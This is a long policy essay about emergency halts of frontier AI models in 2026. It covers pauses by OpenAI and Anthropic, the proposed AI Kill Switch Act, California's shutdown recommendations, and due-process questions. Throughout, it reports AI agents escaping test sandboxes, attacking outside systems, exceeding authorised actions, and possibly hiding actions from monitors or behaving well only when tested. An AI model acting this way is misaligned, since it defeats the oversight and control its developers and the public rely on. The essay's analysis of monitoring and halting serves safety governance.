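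OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, a research prototype, and barred its researchers from using it. The prototype was never meant for public release, so no customer lost access.

OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then decided task by task what else could resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An outside regulator could hardly have made such fine distinctions in the first week.

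On 7 August, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capability under the company's own safety rules. It applied its strictest security and monitoring to Astra without waiting for proof. Some work on Astra met the new requirements and continued, but much of it stopped until engineers could move it to more secure systems, with safety research to be moved first.

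OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while smaller runs provided evidence about how the models behaved.

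On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. The suspicion had proved correct, but OpenAI required adequate protection against the danger before going ahead, so the dangerous capability alone did not prevent the release.

OpenAI also introduced a standing rule for brief suspensions. When its monitoring system detects that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as US pesticide law does once the EPA has produced evidence of a hazard. A low threshold makes sense because a mistaken stop does little harm when staff can lift it within hours. The monitoring is expensive, adding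 roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers.

### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused both training and internal use of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

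Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research systems. Some found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut models down. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding what they were doing.

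Testing the repair by attack was a sensible condition for return, because the August repairs had failed to prevent another escape. But a test can miss a route that a more capable model would find, and the company tested its own work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

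OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, so outsiders who doubted the repairs had no chance to object beforehand.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's own halts

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had shown that the model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI announced no conditions for releasing the model later.

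On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations of its models and had paused, for several weeks, the reinforcement learning exercises it considered riskiest. The trigger was probably its discovery, announced a month earlier, that three of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic itself chose what to stop and when to resume.

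### The halts compared

| Halt | Who decided | Trigger | Standard of proof | Duration | Hearing and review | Return conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government** | | | | | | |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Secretary | Reported bypass of safeguards | None stated | 18 days; Fable 5 returned a day later | Phone calls beforehand; talks afterwards; customer's lawsuit | Negotiated; included a new classifier and government testing |
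| Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, March | Secretary of War | Limits on military use | Finding of "significant" risk | No end date | Chance to respond afterwards; two courts | None stated |
| **Developer** | | | | | | |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | OpenAI | Hugging Face attack; signs of Astra's cyber capability | Company's judgement | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Internal | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
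| Restrictions on Astra, August | OpenAI | Possible critical cyber capability | Could not rule it out | Varied by task | Internal | Move to more secure systems |
| OpenAI's pause, September | OpenAI | Research model reached the internet | Confirmed incident | 11 days | Internal | Repairs, tested by attack |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Poor results in safety tests | Company's own standards | No end date | Internal | None announced |
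| Anthropic's halts, August | Anthropic | Probably its models' break-ins during tests | Company's judgement | Several weeks for training | Internal | Company's judgement |

### Should developers judge their own models?

The strongest reason to leave these decisions to developers is that they know their systems best. OpenAI could stop the riskiest tasks in its research systems and keep safer ones running. Lutnick relied on another company's report, and his order about foreigners also shut out Americans. A developer can also act on evidence that no official has seen. Only OpenAI had the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, and it gave up a planned product because of them.

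Yet outsiders found several of the problems. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. At the time, OpenAI was not applying its closest monitoring to every training run in which models used tools. Amazon told the government about the bypass of Fable 5, and METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. A developer has more information than anyone else, but its staff may not look in the right place, or may have grown used to a risk that would alarm a newcomer.

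Developers also bear only part of the harm their models could cause, so they have reason to accept risks the public would not. The halts of 2026 show that developers sometimes halt a model despite large costs. But outsiders cannot count the times a developer saw similar evidence and carried on, so a record of voluntary halts is weak evidence of how reliably developers stop.

In September, Dario Amodei proposed combining inside knowledge with outside judgement by embedding independent evaluators in the companies that develop frontier models and coordinating checkpoints as capabilities grow. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed his company to embedding evaluators, according to Perez.

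Embedded evaluators could see test results and security logs as they appear, without waiting for an incident. They could also check repairs before work resumes, which METR and Redwood had not done when OpenAI restarted training. In a government suspension, they could provide a finding independent of the regulator, as the grand jury had already done in *FDIC v. Mallen* when it found grounds for the accusation. Amazon's report in June was a weaker substitute for such a finding, because Amazon invests in Anthropic and is a large technology company with its own commercial interests.

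The arrangement's value depends on terms that companies could easily weaken. An evaluator whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss may hesitate to recommend a halt that costs the company millions of dollars a day. A strict confidentiality agreement might also prevent an evaluator from telling anyone outside the company about a serious danger. Perez objects that the September proposals concern the pace of development and leave open who may stop a system already running. To fill that gap, evaluators would need secure funding, protection from dismissal, and a duty to report serious dangers to an authority with the power to order a halt.

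## Proposals of 2026 for emergency orders, tested against the older models

No American official can yet halt a dangerous AI model under a law written for that purpose. A bill in Congress and a set of recommendations in California would each create such a power. The federal bill would let officials act only after an incident, while the California recommendations would let them act on a threat alone, but only if the evidence was strong and the developer had failed to deal with the danger.

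### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers a company that runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

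The revenue test is a poor guide to danger. A new company with a model as capable as OpenAI's but sales of $300 million would be exempt. A large developer's newest model might also be exempt on a literal reading, because it earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, could close these gaps when updating the definitions, which the bill would require within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that.

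Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model down, switching off one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

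### An order only after an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
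- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires death or damage. If a model in public use had hidden its actions from a monitor, the Secretary could stop it before it hurt anyone. A well-founded suspicion that it might do so would not be enough. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the part about what future rules might require companies to be *able* to do.

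The loss-of-control category is also broad enough to include a scheduling assistant that cancels meetings to keep a calendar tidy, because the assistant would be pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary's response has to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over something so trivial. But the trigger still covers harmless mistakes, while being too narrow to cover suspected catastrophes.

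The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing. This is sensible up to a point, because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and developers would test less if every bad result could lead to an order. But OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, and OpenAI could reply that the bill has no such rule. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that covers any conduct affecting systems outside the test.

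In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors describe their bill more generously, as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and future models with "insufficient guardrails". One supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the same announcement that the bill would let the government act on "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

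Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but weak safeguards are not a covered incident under H.R. 9917, and nobody had reported that the model had hidden anything or caused any deaths. If the bill had been in force, the Commerce Department would probably still have had to use export law.

### Records, review and penalties

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance by audit or inspection and report to Congress. Preserving the evidence protects the company as well as the public, since the company may need it to show that the order was a mistake.

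The bill's provisions for review are weaker. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could therefore wait a week for an answer from the official who issued the order and receive no reasons. It could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The company could make the same complaint about delay that won the racehorse trainer John Barchi his case.

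The bill also sets no expiry date for emergency orders and no conditions for returning a model to use. A developer that had repaired its model would have no right to restart it. Congress could borrow the 90-day expiry rule that applies to emergency pesticide suspensions.

Violating an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. For a company with $500 million in annual sales, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. A company with $36.5 billion in annual sales takes in $100 million a day and might decide to pay rather than comply. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would be more effective against a company of that size.

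The official record of the U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as introduced, the first step towards becoming law. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### California's September order

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024 but returned to the idea in 2026. In *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Kuang (2026) attributes the change to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations.

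State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to consider requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with outside verifiers regularly checking that it worked. They also had to consider placing those verifiers inside the companies and widening the list of incidents that developers must report. The order did not give anyone the power to stop a model, although the headline of NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) said California had mandated a kill switch.

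### What the California report recommends

The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. It recommends letting state officials order an immediate halt to a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, gives the standard as "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. Other news accounts describe the required evidence as "credible".

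In a statute, the choice between "credible" and "compelling" evidence would greatly affect how much proof an emergency order needs. Credible evidence could be one qualified evaluator's finding, even if other evaluators dispute it. The D.C. Circuit accepted roughly that for pesticides. "Compelling" suggests something closer to the clear and convincing evidence that federal prosecutors need to detain a dangerous defendant before trial. A legislature could use both standards, requiring credible evidence for an order lasting a few days and compelling evidence to extend it.

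Under either wording, officials could act before an incident, which H.R. 9917 would not allow, but the developer would have the first chance to respond. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the state could step in when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* also includes cases where the company cannot act, and describes a full shutdown as a last resort.

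Letting the developer respond first works like a short prior hearing, and the developer usually knows the quickest way to contain its own model. But the developer can also stall by claiming that it is working on the problem, so the law should set a deadline in hours and name the official who decides whether the response is good enough.

The state's order would take effect immediately and stay in force during court review, though the developer could ask the court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

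Unlike H.R. 9917, this plan provides for ending an order, but its test for doing so needs more work. An imminent danger may pass only because the model is offline, and return when someone switches it on again. The order should end when the developer has repaired the fault or shown that it never existed. For the same reason, the investigation should start while the model is still suspended.

To prepare for an order, developers would also have to agree with their cloud providers on procedures for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent testers would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Because the procedures cover training, they reach further than Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to models on the market.

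The state would need good evidence to use the power well. The report recommends cutting the normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, and requiring licensed verifiers to send regulators their unredacted findings. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues. The report, according to CalMatters, suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself, which would remove much of that pressure.

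Newsom's executive order, however, gives the responsible agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for licensing verifiers. If legislators created the shutdown power early that year, officials would have it before they had a licensed verifier to advise them.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and it returns on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who will succeed Newsom as governor, has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

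### Perez's proposals for systems spread across several companies

Both proposals focus on the developer. Perez is more concerned with AI agents, which several companies may control at once. A travel firm's agent, for example, might use one company's model and run on another company's servers.

Perez proposes that every party in a position to halt the agent should have to maintain a way of doing so. In this example, the model company, the server company and the travel firm would each need one. As a precedent, he cites an 1893 law in which the US Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes so that the driver could control a train's speed. The requirement applied whether or not a particular train had become dangerous.

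He would also let officials give emergency orders to infrastructure companies, such as those that rent out servers. This would help when a developer refused to act, or when nobody could identify the agent's owner in time. Cutting off a server account may also stop unrelated work that depends on it, so officials should use this power only when an order to the developer or operator would fail or come too late.

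Perez's other proposal for preventing harm is to give authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends. This may be the most valuable of the three, because an authority that cannot inspect a model has to rely on the developer's word or a competitor's complaint. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including fallbacks that work without AI. A hospital might keep a manual procedure for sorting emergency patients and train its staff to use it.

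### A model that nobody can clear

A hypothetical case shows how differently the rules would work. A developer released a model three weeks ago, and no incident has occurred. Independent evaluators then report that they cannot rule out that the model would help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Laboratory tests would settle the question in 21 days. The developer thinks the model is safe and wants to keep selling it while the tests run.

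Under H.R. 9917, nobody could order an AI system suspended. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony, but only after an incident. Even if the evaluators had caught the model hiding its knowledge of viruses, that would not have counted as an incident, because it would have happened during structured testing.

California's officials could act the same day if the legislature adopted the plan and the developer refused to respond. But "we cannot rule it out" expresses a lack of knowledge, so it is hard to call it compelling evidence of an imminent threat. It might barely qualify as credible evidence if the evaluators could cite specific worrying results. The state would have a much better case if one of their untrained testers had obtained most of a working method from the model.

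Of the authorities considered here, only the European Commission has a power already in force. Under Article 93, it could ask the developer to restrict the model within the EU, in urgent cases before hearing the developer. A cautious Commission would evaluate the model first, and if it needed the same laboratory tests, it would take at least three weeks to make its request. The evaluators' report would be a good reason to begin that evaluation, but a weak basis for withdrawing the model immediately.

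A rule modelled on the US clinical hold would fit these facts best, because the drug regulator can stop a trial when it has too little information to judge the risk. An official could telephone the developer that afternoon. The model would stay offline until the developer had answered every stated concern and the regulator had accepted the answers.

A rule modelled on doctors' interim orders would send the matter to a tribunal, which could act without deciding whether the model was dangerous, but only after giving the developer a hearing. At the average speed of British dentists' cases in 2025, the hearing would take place nearly four weeks after the referral, when the laboratory tests would already be over. An AI tribunal would have to sit within a day or two to be useful. It would, however, be well suited to choosing conditions short of a full suspension.

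| Rule | Could officials act on this evidence? | Earliest stop | Developer's chance to answer | End of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | No, because no incident has occurred | None | After an order: reconsideration, then the D.C. Circuit | No date or conditions |
| California plan | Doubtful if evidence must be compelling; arguable if credible | Same day, if the developer fails to act | Before, by responding to the danger; afterwards in court | When the imminent danger has passed |
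| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Possibly, most safely after an evaluation | Probably several weeks | Before the request, except in urgent cases | No fixed date |
| Rule modelled on the clinical hold | Yes, because information is missing | Same day | Written response afterwards | When the regulator accepts the response |
| Rule modelled on interim orders | Probably, if the tribunal finds an order necessary | About four weeks at the dentists' pace | Hearing beforehand | Up to 18 months, with reviews at least every six |

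Some invented figures help show what the order should cover. Suspending the whole model costs the developer and its users $10 million a day, or $210 million over 21 days. The evaluators put the chance that the model has the dangerous capability at 5%. If it does, there is a 10% chance that someone will use it to cause a $50 billion catastrophe before the tests finish. The expected harm is therefore $250 million (5% × 10% × $50 billion), and a full suspension is worth $40 million more than it costs.

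A filter that blocked every biology question would cost only $500,000 a day, or $10.5 million over 21 days. If it removed 80% of the risk, it would prevent $200 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of $189.5 million. The full suspension would be the better choice only if the filter removed less than about 20% of the risk, which can happen when, for example, someone has already found a way around it. So the official's first technical question should be how well a narrow measure would work.

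If the tests cleared the model on day 21 and the regulator then took the 30 days allowed for answering a clinical-hold response, the wait would cost another $300 million, more than the suspension during the tests. Rules for holds on AI models already in use should therefore require the regulator to answer within a few days.

The default when an evaluator runs out of time also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that requires federal testing before release but does not let the tester block a model. If the tester misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Under that rule, a model would be released even if the tester could not rule out danger, and understaffing at the testing agency would make unsafe releases more likely. Under a clinical hold, a running trial stays stopped until the agency lifts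 the hold, which protects the public but lets a slow agency prolong a needless stop.

### The developer's claim under *Mathews*

If an American government stopped this model, the developer could argue that it should have had a hearing first. A court would weigh that claim under the three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*.

The developer's private interest is mainly financial, but the losses could be large. George Eldridge would have received his missed benefits if he had won, whereas a developer has no clear way to recover lost sales or customers who move to a rival. A large company can often keep selling its older models, as Anthropic did in June, but a small company with a single product might go out of business.

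The risk of a mistake is higher than it was in Eldridge's case, because doctors were reporting on an illness they knew how to diagnose, while evaluators are still working out how to measure what an AI model can do. The developer may know that a test used the wrong settings, or that a filter already blocks the answers in question. A reply from its engineers could correct such an error in a few hours, so even a short exchange before the order is highly valuable.

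The government's interest in preventing mass deaths is about as strong as any interest can be, and it justifies acting before a full hearing. But the cost of hearings hardly matters here. It weighed heavily against Eldridge because the disability programme had a huge number of claimants. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so a government can afford to give each a fast and thorough hearing.

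A court would therefore probably accept an immediate order if officials told the developer their reasons, considered any reply it could give within hours, and gave it a full hearing within days. California's plan comes closer to this than H.R. 9917 does, because courts can review its orders from the start. But the right to ask for an injunction does little for a developer unless the judge can get expert evidence quickly.

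### False alarms and political misuse

Evaluators may soon be unable to rule out dangerous capabilities in any new frontier model. If that were enough to justify a suspension, officials could suspend every new model. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparing to slow the automation of AI research but leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. It recommends intervening only against activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

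The best safeguard against false alarms is to match the severity of the order to the strength of the evidence. Before release, officials should be able to make a developer wait for a short, fixed period just because information is missing. Once people depend on a model, officials should also need some sign of danger, such as a failed test, and should start with the narrowest measure likely to work. An order that expires after two weeks unless officials produce new evidence limits the harm from each mistake.

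Developers worry, with good reason, that emergency orders could be misused for political ends. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, although the D.C. Circuit later upheld the designation under a different statute. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consult two other officials, but both answer to the same president as the Secretary. In California, the report came out in the same week that the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. Different officials made those decisions, but a developer could still fear that officials would use an emergency order to win a dispute with it.

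The government stopped Fable 5 without an AI law and gave no written reasons, so refusing to create an emergency power does not prevent misuse. A good statute would require an independent evaluator's finding, published reasons where security allows, and a court hearing within days. H.R. 9917 requires none of these. It also leaves officials free to use export control when they cannot meet the bill's test, so Congress should decide when the new power replaces existing ones.

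### Users who depend on the model and rivals who do not stop

Shutting down a model can hurt people who had no part in the dispute. If hospitals use it to sort emergency patients, a sudden stop could kill someone within an hour. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and a requirement that customers can be moved to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could consider both and still leave them out of the rules.

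The law should require backups in advance for uses where an interruption could kill, because an official cannot create one on the day of an emergency. Otherwise, operators without a backup would have a good argument against every shutdown, since it would endanger their patients. The order should also let work already under way reach a safe stopping point, as the Boeing 737 MAX order did for aircraft in flight.

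President Trump objects that American restraint would help China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he wrote in September, according to NDTV Profit. This is a serious objection to long, industry-wide halts, but a weaker one to stopping a single model for three weeks, particularly if its developer can continue its other work. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues in the announcement from Congressman Ted Lieu's office that developers able to shut down their agents will win more customers. He may be right about the ability to stop, but a developer does not become more competitive while its model is offline.

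The reply also depends on the kind of danger. If officials fear that criminals will misuse a model, suspending it does less good when a rival's model is equally capable. If they fear that the model itself will attack other systems, suspending it prevents that attack whatever rivals do. Officials should therefore compare the suspected model with those already available when they are worried about misuse, but they should not refuse to stop an out-of-control model merely because a competitor has a similar one.

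Because H.R. 9917 has a revenue threshold, the Secretary could stop a large developer's model after an incident but not a small domestic competitor's identical one. A threshold based on what a model can do would treat both models equally.

### Free speech and federal law

A chatbot produces text, so a developer could argue that a shutdown censors speech. American courts are very suspicious of orders that stop speech in advance. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to AI output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

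The government's position is strongest when an order concerns what a system does, such as breaking into computers. The virus case is harder because the danger lies in the text itself. An order that blocks only answers about viruses singles out a subject, which usually makes courts more suspicious. If the evidence of danger is good, a court should still prefer that order to a full shutdown, which would block answers on every other subject too.

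California also faces federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026). A presidential order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court. It might argue that a Californian shutdown would interfere with business in every other state.

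The state could respond by stopping the model only for users in California. This would be technically easier than Anthropic's task in June, because companies can estimate a user's location more readily than their nationality. But it would do little against a catastrophe, since someone in Nevada could still use the model to make a virus. A federal power is therefore better for the gravest dangers, though a state power is better than none while Congress does nothing. H.R. 9917 would leave state safety laws in place, overriding state law only to exempt companies' confidential submissions from public-records requests.

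### Copies nobody can recall

According to Al Bayan, California's report accepts that disabling models already running on independent servers would be difficult. H.R. 9917 has a similar limit. It might not cover a developer that only published its model's weights and did not host the model for anyone, although the Secretary, when updating the definitions, would have to consider how developers release weights.

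Perez's power over infrastructure would help with copies of a frontier model that serve many users, because those need rented servers or a data centre. It would not reach a copy on a private computer or in a country that refused to cooperate. An order therefore works best before publication. Afterwards, governments should put more effort into defences against the specific danger, such as screening purchases of the genetic material needed to make a virus.

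### Where the comparison with a suspended doctor fails

The six months between reviews of a doctor's interim order would be far too long for an AI model. Unlike a doctor, a model can serve millions of people at once, and a fault in one copy is usually in all of them, so a dangerous model could do enormous damage while officials prepared for a hearing. A safe model that was suspended could lose most of its customers before the first review.

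A tribunal can learn something from a doctor's 20 years of safe practice because it is judging the same person. But a developer's new model may behave quite differently from the old one, even if they share a name, so the old model's safety record is weak evidence about the new one. A regulator should be careful about accepting that record in place of fresh tests.

A suspended model should be easier to investigate than a suspended surgeon, at least in principle, because evaluators can run it thousands of times on isolated computers without putting patients or customers at risk. But a model may behave well because it detects a test, so evaluators also need the records of how it behaved in ordinary use.

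A doctor also speaks for himself at a hearing, and he is the one who suffers if the tribunal gets it wrong. The developer that speaks for an AI model wants to sell it. The developer may know about a danger that it would rather not disclose, and the tribunal cannot learn much by questioning the model instead. The hearing therefore has to include evaluators with their own access to the model and someone to speak for the customers who depend on it.
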